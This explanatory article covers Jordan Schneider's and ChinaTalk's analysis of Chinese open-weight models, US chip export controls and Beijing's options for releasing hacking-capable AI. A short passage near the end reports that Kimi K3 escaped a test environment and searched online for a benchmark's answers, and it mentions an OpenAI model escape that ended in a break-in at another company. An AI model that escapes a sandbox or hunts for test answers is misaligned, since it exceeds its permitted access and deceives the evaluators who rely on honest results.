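# Jordan Schneider on Chinese open-weight models and the open-source AI competition

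## Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk and the Chinese open-weight releases

Jordan Schneider is the founder and editor-in-chief of ChinaTalk, a podcast, newsletter and small think tank on China and technology. Since January 2025, when the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released a model that alarmed American investors, he has repeatedly discussed how Chinese companies train AI models that come close to the best American ones and then post them online for anyone to download. Schneider asks why the companies give away models that are so expensive to make, whether releasing them defeats the US rules that limit China's access to advanced chips, and how Washington should respond.

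Schneider came to the subject through China, not computing. He studied history at Yale and then worked at the hedge fund Bridgewater. He told the host Sebastian Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that in 2017 he applied to every fellowship he could find that would send him to Asia. The Yenching Academy at Peking University accepted him, and he earned a master's degree in economics there. During three years in China he started ChinaTalk and worked for Kuaishou, a short-video company, which assigned him to Brazil. By his own account he spent most of that job recording podcasts. He has also worked for the Rhodium Group, a research firm, and, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Jordan Schneider*, for the Eurasia Group.

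ChinaTalk lists four staff besides Schneider: Lily Ottinger, Irene Zhang, Aqib Zakaria and Quinn Ennis. Ottinger, Zhang and Zakaria argue with him on air about Chinese models, and several of the ideas in ChinaTalk's coverage are theirs. Past funders include Anthropic, an American lab that competes directly with the Chinese developers. In a talk covered by the Yale Daily News (2023), Schneider said he tries to "spotlight and interrogate" the best writing on China's emerging technology, a role closer to that of an editor and interviewer than a theorist.

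### Open weights, open source and closed access

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the model can predict and generate text. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* uses these weights to explain the difference between the American and Chinese approaches. American labs generally keep the weights of their strongest models on private servers. Customers never have the model itself, and instead use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights publicly, and anyone with enough hardware can run and alter the model.

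An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how it works, though researchers still dispute how much of the training process a developer has to disclose. An open-weight release can leave the training data entirely unknown. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the magazine that people often mix up the two terms. Nearly everyone in this debate, Schneider included, calls models "open source" when they are only open-weight. Even *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article celebrating Chinese openness in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explains that in AI the phrase primarily refers to open weights.

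Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is free to download, but its licence restricts companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the clause and notes that Moonshot consistently avoids calling the model open source. Some press reports wrongly described the terms as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, which an earlier Kimi model used.

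Hardware also limits who can run K3, whose weights fill 1.56 terabytes. In July 2026 Zakaria, relaying an argument by the technology investor Kevin Xu, estimated that running the model takes about a dozen GPUs (the processors that do most AI work) and a couple of million dollars. A large company can easily afford that, but a hobbyist cannot.

### What a firm can do with downloaded weights

Cursor, a US company that sells an AI coding tool, is a well-documented example. In March 2026 it launched a coding model called Composer 2. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the company compared possible starting models on criteria that included coding knowledge and how well each one predicted Cursor's own code. It picked Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot release with 1.04 trillion parameters, and changed its weights in two stages. The first stage continued the model's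 basic training on a large body of data, most of it code. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its weights are shifted towards whatever scores well. These tasks imitated real sessions in Cursor's product. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public tests of programming ability, which put it near the best systems of the time.

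Cursor could not have done this with a closed model. A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic can pay for answers to its requests, and perhaps for whatever tuning service the owner chooses to sell, but it cannot retrain the weights as it likes or move the model to other machines. It also has nothing to fall back on if the owner raises the price or withdraws the product. This was a pressing problem for Cursor. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) points out that the company competes with OpenAI and Anthropic while depending on their models.

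Cursor did not mention the Chinese base model at launch. Moonshot employees found it by examining Composer 2. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, then said that the base accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks, a US hosting firm, under an authorised commercial partnership. So an American product can be built on Chinese weights without its users knowing, and the Chinese developer may still have a commercial relationship with the firms that use its model.

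### Compute, chip controls and distillation

Compute usually means the chips and data-centre capacity that AI needs. Training a model uses compute once, while inference, which means running the finished model for users, uses it for every request. For a popular model, inference soon uses more compute in total than training did. Schneider relies heavily on this difference, because a lab can have enough chips to build an excellent model but too few to run it for paying customers.

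In July 2026, three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights gets round the shortage, since other companies can then serve the model from data centres they have already paid for.

The shortage is partly a result of American policy. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models and of the equipment for manufacturing advanced chips, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). It has revised these controls often since. They cover the chips and the tools a Chinese manufacturer such as Huawei would need to produce equivalents, but they do not stop a Chinese lab from posting model weights or an American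 company from downloading them.

The distance between the United States and China in AI can be measured by the model gap or the compute ratio. Schneider thinks most people watch the model gap, but that the compute ratio is the better guide to who will gain from AI. The model gap is the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one. Talking to Mallaby in late July 2026, Schneider put it at 18 months when ChatGPT appeared, then nine, then back up to twelve, and "maybe now down to six". The compute ratio compares the AI compute available outside China with the amount available to China. Citing ChinaTalk's own calculations, he gave it as 10 or 12 to one at one point in the conversation and 10 to 13 to one at another. He expects the ratio to hold for five years.

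Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It doesn't require the stronger model's weights, and the outputs can be obtained through an ordinary API account, so keeping a model closed only partly protects it. American AI companies want Washington to act against Chinese labs that distil their models, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026). Schneider treats distillation as one ingredient of what he calls fast following, which means staying a few months behind the leader by reproducing its advances at lower cost. The other ingredients, in his view, are good researchers, some creative ideas and enough compute for training.

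### The releases, from R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek released V3, a base model, the day after Christmas 2024. It released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. In ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, an interview from the following weeks, Kevin Xu told Schneider that both dates were terrible for publicity and that the West took about a week to grasp what R1 meant. When it did, the chip designer Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.

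Alibaba had been developing its Qwen family of models long before DeepSeek made headlines, and developers around the world were already using them. Much of Qwen's importance lies in what other people build from it. Singapore's national AI programme used it to build a model for South-East Asian languages, released in late 2025. Cursor's researchers tested their training method on a small Qwen model while preparing Composer 2.

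Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The pace picked up a year later, when Z.ai, a Beijing lab also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot followed in mid-July 2026 with the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. On Moonshot's benchmarks, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but trailed Claude Fable 5. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk staff podcast from that week, Zakaria said that Americans had believed they were pulling away from China and that the two releases had shattered that illusion.

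At that point K3 was available only through Moonshot's own services. The company had promised the weights for 27 July, and the *Kimi-K3* (2026) page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, carried a countdown. Willison recorded the weights' arrival on 27 July, and Lv (2026) confirmed it the next day in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

Schneider was less impressed than some of his colleagues, because to him K3 was still "pre-Mythos". Claude Mythos is Anthropic's April 2026 model, whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws changed the Trump administration's mind about AI safety. Anthropic first gave it to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems. Staged release is difficult to combine with open weights, because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied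 them. ChinaTalk calls any model with comparable hacking ability "Mythos-class", and much of what Schneider's team writes about Beijing concerns what happens when a Chinese lab has one ready to publish.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the newest of these releases. Moonshot opened it to API customers on 23 October 2026, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the weights' publication on 5 November. Like K3, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it uses only about 104 billion of them at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed for each answer, although the whole model must still be held in memory. Huawei announced support for running it on its Ascend 950 systems. The independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53. Willison (2026) wrote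 in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had ever ranked so high relative to frontier models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights. Schneider made his estimate of a six-month gap three months before this launch.

### How Schneider's views are recorded

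Schneider has discussed these questions mostly in conversation, and has written comparatively little about them under his own name. He interviews guests, tries out an argument to see how they respond, and sometimes takes a side because nobody else in the room has. Even *China's Mythos Moment*, ChinaTalk's July 2026 set of three scenarios for a Chinese Mythos-class model, is a team product. Zakaria, Ottinger and Zhang each wrote one scenario, and Schneider gave Zhang's, in which the state takes the model for itself, a 15 per cent chance.

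Schneider's conversation with Mallaby is the fullest single statement of his position. The Council on Foreign Relations published the episode on 28 July 2026 with a machine-made transcript and a warning about errors. Some errors are harmless, such as "touchy BT" for ChatGPT, but others affect who said what. The objection that America would have to secure every system, not only its own, appears under Schneider's name, but it argues against his view, and Mallaby continues directly with "Second thing". The description of open weights as China's "counterweapon" to the chip controls is also Mallaby's.

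Some of Schneider's remarks are also less reliable than others. On the staff podcast, Zhang worried that K3 cost more than earlier Chinese models, which would hurt poorer countries. Schneider answered that the cost would not matter once the weights were out. By the time he spoke to Mallaby, three days before the release, he had softened this to "we'll see". On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $15 per million of output. First-day prices are weak evidence, but they favoured Zhang's view.

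## Why Chinese labs give their models away, and whether they will continue

Schneider does not think anyone in Beijing planned the open releases. In his Council on Foreign Relations interview, he called them an "emergent strategy" that began because the early Chinese models weren't very good and hardly anyone would have tried them unless they were free. Xi Jinping endorsed the practice later, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

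Kevin Xu also told ChinaTalk the same month that open source was never a national strategy dictated from the top. The 2025 Interconnects essay *On China's open source AI trajectory* argues that the companies probably chose openness to catch up with American rivals and win users quickly, while the central government still treated AI as a fringe issue. But official support is older than Schneider's summary suggests. Premier Li Qiang backed open-source models in March 2025, and the government's "AI+" plan, approved that July, included goals for how many China should have.

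Many of the researchers also believe in openness. Lily Ottinger, who has toured several Chinese labs, told ChinaTalk that their researchers learned a great deal from open-source software before the AI boom and feel strongly that they should give back. "This is in our blood", some told her. Schneider accepts that the labs' chief executives are sincere. Openness also suits their interests. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases help start-ups attract investors and talent.

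### Who can afford to give a model away

A company can profit from giving one product away if it sells a complement, meaning something people buy more of as a result. Schneider's example is Nvidia, which sells the chips that free models run on. Alibaba can likewise charge customers to run Qwen on its cloud, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable complement to sell.

Owning a cloud business makes it affordable for a lab to give its models away, but it doesn't seem to determine which labs do so. Alibaba would be the most open of the four if selling a complement such as cloud services were the deciding factor. But it keeps some of its models closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, and Aqib Zakaria uses Alibaba's Qwen as his example of a closed-weight release. Moonshot, which has no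 cloud, has published its strongest models.

The labs without complements earn little. Schneider told Mallaby that Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, made "like $150 million last year or something", but did not make clear whether he meant each company or both together. Irene Zhang calls Z.ai the leader in installing models on clients' own machines, and it also does some government work. But by the time the ChinaTalk team discussed Kimi K3, Z.ai's shares had fallen 45 per cent in a month, and Schneider thought K3 had hurt the company.

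Moonshot has shown less interest in selling things. Ottinger visited its Beijing office and met relaxed people in their thirties, many of them from Carnegie Mellon, who did not seem worried about money. This reminded Schneider of OpenAI in 2021, when it did not yet need a business. He valued Moonshot at $75 billion and, a few minutes later, at $30 billion, both far below the $1 trillion he gave for Anthropic.

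Still, Moonshot cares about revenue, as K3's licence shows. It also sells access to its models before it posts the weights. For almost two weeks it was the only seller of K3.1 Pro, charging $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison notes that this matches the price of GPT-6.1 Sol. People's Daily argues that open developers can build sustainable businesses on cloud services, agent platforms and fine-tuning. Schneider objects that a lab short of chips can't sell enough of any of these.

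DeepSeek has needed customers the least. Its owner, Liang Wenfeng, also owns the hedge fund High-Flyer and has spent the fund's money on AI research. In Schneider's telling, Liang offers investors a science lab of about 300 people, compares it to the Manhattan Project and does not want to hear about business models. In Mallaby's paraphrase, Liang thinks products are for losers. Still, according to Zhang, DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) by July 2026 from backers including Tencent, the battery maker CATL and some state funds. Liang put in 20 billion yuan of that himself to protect his control. In October, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that the company was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, and that CNBC's sources thought the amount might reach $15 billion.

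Schneider grants that patient investors can keep a company going for a very long time, citing Amazon and Tesla. Training a model is expensive but does not yet cost a Chinese lab tens of billions of dollars, and the labs have a protected home market where they could start charging for their models. But he doubts they can keep pace with American companies that have the compute to sell their models widely and the income to reinvest. "You kind of need to sell something in order to keep growing", he said of Moonshot. Without sales, the money has to come from investors who stay excited or from the state.

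Beijing could afford to pay the top labs to drive down the global price of AI. Schneider wrote in ChinaTalk's scenario article that this would cost far less than Xi has already spent on cars, solar power and semiconductors, though he gave no figure. He did not believe such a policy existed in July 2026, but he saw hints of one in Xi's speech and in the investment in DeepSeek. Zhang drew nearly the opposite conclusion from DeepSeek's fundraising, because plenty of state funds would gladly have invested more and Liang used his own money instead. That would be odd if the company had accepted a role as national champion.

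### Why Schneider expects the best models to close

Schneider's larger argument is that the gains to China from releasing a powerful model are diffuse, while the harms fall on a "paranoid security state" that does not want to share the ability to hack. The gains are good publicity around the world and some damage to the Western AI industry. Xi is also fond of what Chinese strategists call an assassin's mace, a weapon that lets the weaker side surprise the stronger one. Schneider doubts that Xi would release such a weapon on Hugging Face for good publicity.

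The claim that the gains are diffuse is the easiest to dispute, because some of the benefits go to particular companies that the government listens to. Ottinger observes in the same article that everyone with the expertise to brief Beijing on AI also has a stake in the race. She offers this as a warning about bad incentives, but it also means that openness has a better-organised lobby than Schneider allows.

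A September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is further evidence that the security services are worried. Chen listed six major risks from AI and put the threat to political security first. According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, he described Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Both models are American, so Chen's article shows alarm about AI hacking but doesn't show that the ministry wants to stop Chinese labs from publishing weights.

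Schneider and others disagree about which harm would change Beijing's mind. Schneider often mentions separatists and dissidents. Webster thinks them an unlikely trigger, because anyone using AI to mobilise people inside China would still have to pay for hardware and get past identity checks and surveillance. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests much more plausible. Ottinger points out that the state has collected unpatched software flaws for years and seems to feel safe at home. Schneider's best reply, on the staff podcast, was that China has never had an equivalent of WikiLeaks. Foreign governments that hack China do not usually publish what they find, he argued, but a private group with a few million dollars and a grudge might do so.

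Schneider puts little weight on Xi's 2026 speech. It reminded him of Davos in 2017, when Xi presented China as a defender of open trade. Beijing soon used economic pressure against South Korea over an American missile-defence system, and disputes with Japan and Australia followed. The wording of the 2026 speech also leaves Xi room to change course. He called for encouraging "open source and openness", but Webster notes that his next point was about risk and keeping AI controllable. Xi closed with a line about adapting to circumstances, which Zhang traced to a debate in 81 BC over how far the state should control the salt and iron industries.

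Schneider is not certain. He also asked his colleagues to consider that the cybersecurity experts might be wrong, and that the release of a Chinese Mythos might cause only a brief disturbance. In that case, Beijing's habit of treating AI as an ordinary technology would look sensible.

### The July 2026 forecast

ChinaTalk's article imagines three ways Beijing might handle the country's first Mythos-class model. In a staged release, ministries and state companies get it first, trusted private companies follow, and the public waits. In an unrestricted release, the lab simply posts the weights. In the third, the state keeps the full model, partly nationalises the lab and lets the public have a weakened version. The four staff members gave these probabilities:

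| | Staged release | Unrestricted release | Nationalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Ottinger | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Zhang | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Schneider considers nationalisation unlikely because he thinks Xi learned from his crackdown on technology companies that the state can't produce this kind of breakthrough alone. He expects tighter rules and minority state shareholdings instead. Zakaria became more confident in an unrestricted release after K3 appeared "without any fuss". Ottinger thinks officials want Chinese developers to have the best tools, but she expects rival labs to resist sharing a model with one another and regulators to find reasons to keep evaluating it. Zhang points to China's history of secret strategic projects, including its nuclear weapons programme. She argues that an AI model would be easier to hide than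 a mine or a factory, since outsiders aren't even sure how much compute China has.

The forecast does not quite measure Schneider's claim that the best models will close, because a staged release can end with the full weights online, a weakened open version, or only paid access. The article's story ends with a weakened open model, while Z.ai sells the full version. Releases could therefore be staged, as Schneider expects, and the best models' full weights could still end up online.

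### The debate with Sheehan and Xu

That distinction matters for the argument he recorded for ChinaTalk, shortly before Xi's speech, with Xu and Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All three thought some kind of delayed release was likely, but they disagreed about whether the weights would eventually come out.

Sheehan's case begins with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, whose approvals held up models for three to six months in 2023. The process has since become more like registration, but labs still have to run a series of tests, mostly for political and social content, and give the CAC access to the model. Sheehan expects the CAC to add cyber tests. The CAC also talks to the companies constantly, and at least a year or two earlier it was meeting weekly with their policy staff, so he thinks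 no lab would surprise it with a dangerous model. Schneider brought up Didi, the ride-hailing company that listed its shares after officials had told it not to. Xu replied that a stock listing was a separate topic, and that no Chinese company had ever released a model to the public without giving notice.

Both guests also thought openness was too useful for Beijing to abandon. Since 2023 China has presented itself as the country that shares AI while America hoards it, and Sheehan expected any restrictions to preserve that image, with models still shared after some internal security checks. Xu noted that MiniMax's chief executive had just pledged 1 per cent of the company's market value to open source, and that Z.ai's founder had restated his company's commitment to it in a leaked memo. Xu reasoned that people in contact with the regulators would not say such things if a ban were coming. Schneider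 thought they might be trying to resist one.

He told them he thought they were both wrong on this point. If AI keeps improving quickly, he argued, two months of private access may not be enough for China to secure its systems, and new dangers may appear before it has fixed the old ones. The two-month delay would then become six months, and the case for slowing down would keep getting stronger. He said a single memo reporting that a separatist group had used a Chinese open model to steal and leak party documents would be a dramatic shock to the system.

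Xu answered that Schneider was confusing a model's power with how a company releases it. Once banks and power grids have patched their systems, he argued, open weights are hardly more dangerous than paid access, because few organisations have the hardware to use them and governments can watch those that do. Schneider was not persuaded, because a company can strip hacking out of a service it runs itself and trace whoever misuses it, which is harder with weights on someone else's machines. He also noted that people already smuggle Nvidia chips. Sheehan came closer to Schneider's view, saying that North Korea or a rich criminal group could put open weights to use. But he also reported a tentative consensus among his contacts in cybersecurity that the chaos would be temporary, which would let China wait it out and then resume open releases.

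Sheehan's confidence in the regulator looks weaker by the end of the conversation, when he says that Chinese companies test for extreme risks far less thoroughly than American ones, and that China has no equivalent of the British and American AI institutes that specialise in such tests. Submitting a model to the regulator is not much use if neither the company nor the regulator knows what the model can do. Schneider also concedes that Beijing has not dismissed AI safety as a Western plot, as he once expected it would.

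### What has happened since

Reuters reported in early July that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (Li, 2026) described Beijing as weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was not clear that they would take effect. ChinaTalk's scenario article slightly overstates the report when it says Beijing was considering having models "barred from public release or restricted to domestic use". The Straits Times' version of the report attributes that proposal to a roundtable of legal experts in May.

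Sheehan had guessed that the ministry wanted a veto over exports, like the one China gave itself over TikTok's recommendation algorithm. In October the government published draft export controls that come close to such a veto. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). It is unclear whether such rules would cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

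Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November despite the draft, and three weeks later the Communist Party's newspaper praised the release. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a test environment and went online to look for a benchmark's answers. Schneider had told Mallaby that this kind of incident would alarm Beijing, but Beijing did not visibly react. However, K3's escape was milder than the OpenAI escape Schneider had in mind, which ended in a break-in at another company, and he was talking about a model deployed in China.

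Moonshot's handling of K3.1 Pro fits none of the three scenarios. The company presented the removal of hacking data as its own policy, saying it did not want open weights to extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". The removal had a modest effect. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81 per cent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version that kept the data and 33.3 per cent for the earlier K3. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent.

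Schneider's forecast applies only once China has a Mythos-class model, and nobody has shown that it does. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang promised one before the end of 2026, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expected one in February 2027. In June researchers rated GLM-5.2 level with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios but behind American models in other areas, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). The security company Qihoo 360 has claimed to have a Mythos-class product, a claim Schneider laughed off. K3 was clearly not in that class. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that British and American government testers scored it at 32.2 per cent overall for cyber ability, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models.

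K3.1 Pro is harder to judge because its 81 per cent comes from a different test and can't be compared with the government figures. Moonshot says the model remains behind the best closed ones, but those have improved since April, so it could trail them and still match the original Mythos. If outside testing shows that K3.1 Pro or V4.1-Flash matches it, China's Mythos moment has already happened, and it most resembled the unrestricted release that Schneider gave a one-in-five chance.

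## Whether open weights undercut chip export controls

Some commentators took DeepSeek's R1 as proof that the American chip controls were useless, because the company had built a reasoning model similar to OpenAI's o1, apparently with little compute. In late January 2025 Schneider rushed out a ChinaTalk interview with Miles Brundage, who had run policy research at OpenAI, because he felt these "terrible takes" needed correcting. A week later Schneider discussed the controls with Kevin Xu.

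### The argument over DeepSeek R1

Brundage said DeepSeek had become efficient because it was short of chips, but would have done better with more of them. He argued that if scarcity were an advantage, the United States should take chips away from its own companies. He cited an interview in which DeepSeek's owner, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. R1 was among the first reasoning models that worked, and Brundage expected later ones to benefit from much more compute. He said OpenAI's larger stock of chips had let it move quickly from o1 to o3.

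Schneider accepted that chip export controls hadn't stopped Chinese progress and had probably made DeepSeek more efficient, but he saw no evidence that they had backfired. He worried that Nvidia would use DeepSeek's R1 model to argue for looser rules.

Brundage then imagined that everyone had the best possible model, shrunk as far as possible without losing intelligence. A country would still want to use it for cyber operations, homework and cancer research all at once, and to make hundreds of attempts at each hard problem. That takes chips, so he thought the controls would matter even if both countries had the same model.

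Schneider's own points were briefer. He said the controls could be useless only if nobody in China wanted to buy the chips. He also found the Biden administration "somewhat disingenuous" for presenting the controls as purely military. The Cold War was largely a contest of economic growth, he argued, and for growth a country would rather have a hundred von Neumanns than five. (John von Neumann was a mathematician whom Brundage had used as an example of extreme intelligence.)

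Schneider's test later became harder to apply. On ChinaTalk's July 2026 staff podcast, he said that Beijing did not really want American chips even when Washington offered them, because it wanted Chinese companies to make their own, and that ByteDance and Alibaba would just have to deal with it. The companies training the models evidently still wanted the chips, so Beijing's reluctance doesn't show that the controls are useless.

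Xu thought the controls had worked "reasonably well" and that Chinese labs would have gone much further without them. He told ChinaTalk that people were confusing the tactical question of whether the controls slow China down with the strategic question of why America wants to slow it down, which he thought Donald Trump might answer differently. In the same conversation, Schneider pointed out that China still had plenty of compute, some of it held by local governments, and that DeepSeek could get more by partnering with a large cloud company.

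Brundage's and Xu's claims about the effect of the controls are judgements, because nobody can observe how far the Chinese labs would have gone without them. R1 was also a poor test of their effect because, according to Xu, DeepSeek had probably run its own data centre since 2019, three years before the controls began.

### From the model gap to the compute ratio

Schneider gave a fuller version of the argument in his July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview. Chinese and American researchers are about equally inventive over the medium term, he said, and both countries can gather or pay for training data, so neither gains a lasting advantage from algorithms or data. Rivals can also copy a finished model by stealing its weights or imitating its methods, and if the weights are open, they only have to download them. A country's gains from AI therefore depend on how much AI it can run,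 which is why he thinks the compute ratio matters more than the model gap.

Schneider's estimates of the model gap have fluctuated between about six months and 18 months, while his estimates of the West's advantage in advanced chips have been steadier. Effron (2025), in *Ep 78*, summarised his view in December 2025 as an advantage of 10 to 15 times, and his July 2026 figure was 10 to 13 times. He expects that advantage to last five years because factories and chipmaking tools are slow to build and easy to count. Analysts can compare the future capacity of TSMC, Samsung and Intel with the likely output of Huawei and SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer.

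ChinaTalk calculated the ratio itself, and smuggling makes any such total uncertain. The research firm SemiAnalysis has data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Schneider said the ratio covers chip production and access to cloud computing, but he did not explain how it accounts for smuggled chips.

An example shows what the ratio does and doesn't imply. Suppose the same open model runs on 100 units of compute outside China and 10 inside, and each unit does one unit of useful work. Then suppose Chinese engineers double their efficiency, and finally that each side runs out of useful work at 20 units.

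| Illustrative case | Work done outside China | Work done inside China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same efficiency | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| Chinese efficiency doubles | 100 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Each side needs only 20 units | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 |

Doubling efficiency halves China's disadvantage, but only while the improvement stays in China. If a lab publishes its methods along with the weights, as DeepSeek has often done, companies elsewhere can adopt them and the disadvantage goes back towards 10 to one. Saturated demand would weaken Schneider's argument more, because America would then have little use for its extra chips.

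His colleagues doubted the value of further progress, but for a different reason. Lily Ottinger said that existing models can already do many tasks, and Aqib Zakaria wondered how much Mythos 73 could add to productivity after Mythos 72. If they are right, better models are worth less than Americans hope. That would strengthen Schneider's argument, because the number of copies a country can run matters more if an older model is good enough.

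The ratio also compares China with the rest of the world, not with the United States. Because China has about a sixth of the world's people, 100 units of compute outside China and 10 inside would give the rest of the world only twice as much per person. Schneider's conclusion about American power therefore also depends on how much of the compute outside China the United States owns or can direct, which the ratio doesn't measure.

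### Two worlds and the income of American labs

On the staff podcast, Schneider compared two ways the next three to five years could go. In one, Chinese labs keep releasing free models that are nearly as good as the best, and nobody makes much money developing models. In the other, closed models stay nine to twelve months ahead, and anyone who wants top-quality AI has to buy it from OpenAI, Anthropic or perhaps Google DeepMind.

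He argued for a world in which AI models are free and asked Zakaria to argue the other side. He said development would probably go "a little slower", but the rest of the world would still run ten times as many AI agents as China. Customers would also stop paying the labs what he called a tax, a third of which he guessed goes back into research. He said "the point of AI is not to make labs money" but to raise productivity.

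Sebastian Mallaby objected that American companies can run Kimi K3 on American clouds, so China's shortage of chips does not limit its use there. Every customer who switches to K3 takes revenue from the labs that pay for the most advanced research. Schneider's productivity argument still holds, because K3 running in Virginia uses compute outside China and makes the world outside China more productive. But he conceded to Mallaby that the labs' lost sales were "a significant long term threat to the business", which was gloomier than he had sounded on the staff podcast a few days earlier.

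Neither man estimated the size of the loss. Mallaby himself understood that K3 was cheap per token but not per completed task. Schneider said hardly anyone was paying for Chinese models because American ones still offered better value, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to price their models to keep that advantage. Price cuts might keep customers, but they would also reduce the money available for research. Some customers already use Chinese models to depend less on the American labs, as Cursor did when it built its coding model on Kimi.

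Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, is much more pessimistic about Schneider's first world. According to Scientific American, he wrote that the dominance of open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Ball's employer has a great deal to lose from competition with free models, but Zakaria, who doesn't work for a lab, raised a similar problem. He said that if customers stop caring about the difference between the best model and a free one, neither kind of developer can make money and somebody will have to support both. Schneider replied only, "I think they'll figure it out."

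Companies that profit from selling something else could pay for some of the research. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model whose licence requires some commercial users to share revenue. The next day, Lambert (2026) said in *Podcast #21* that Amazon and Nvidia, which both have their own chips, were trying to turn models into a commodity. But he placed Ergo below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Amazon has not yet shown that it will pay for a model at the frontier.

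Open weights let Chinese models take income from the labs despite the chip controls, which restrict what Chinese companies can buy but don't stop an American company from running a Chinese model. It's much less clear that the lost income would slow American research by only "a little". Schneider's estimate depends on other investors replacing the money, and he did not say who they would be.

### Training and rented chips

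Zakaria also asked why GLM-5.2 and K3 had narrowed the gap when China has so much less compute and its models should be falling further behind. This is the hardest question for supporters of the controls. He wondered whether Chinese labs were using chips in Malaysia, or whether the emphasis on compute was just "cope".

Schneider's answer was mostly about deployment. He again doubted that a lab can earn money without enough compute to serve customers. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Moonshot could train such a good model. He came closer to explaining this when he said that a Chinese lab with hundreds of billions of dollars could buy compute for as long as America allowed it, although the chips would "just be in Malaysia".

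Chinese companies have had several ways to use restricted chips, including buying them through foreign subsidiaries. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explained to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* how the US government had allowed this by mistake. Since 2023 the rules had barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration replaced that provision with a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration then declined to enforce. With neither in effect, some companies concluded that they could legally ship Nvidia's best chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

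The Commerce Department closed this loophole with emergency guidance on a Sunday at the end of May 2026. Schneider called the episode a "bureaucratic screwup" and asked how many chips had been shipped before officials noticed. McGuire didn't know. Because the sales needed no licence, the sellers didn't have to report them.

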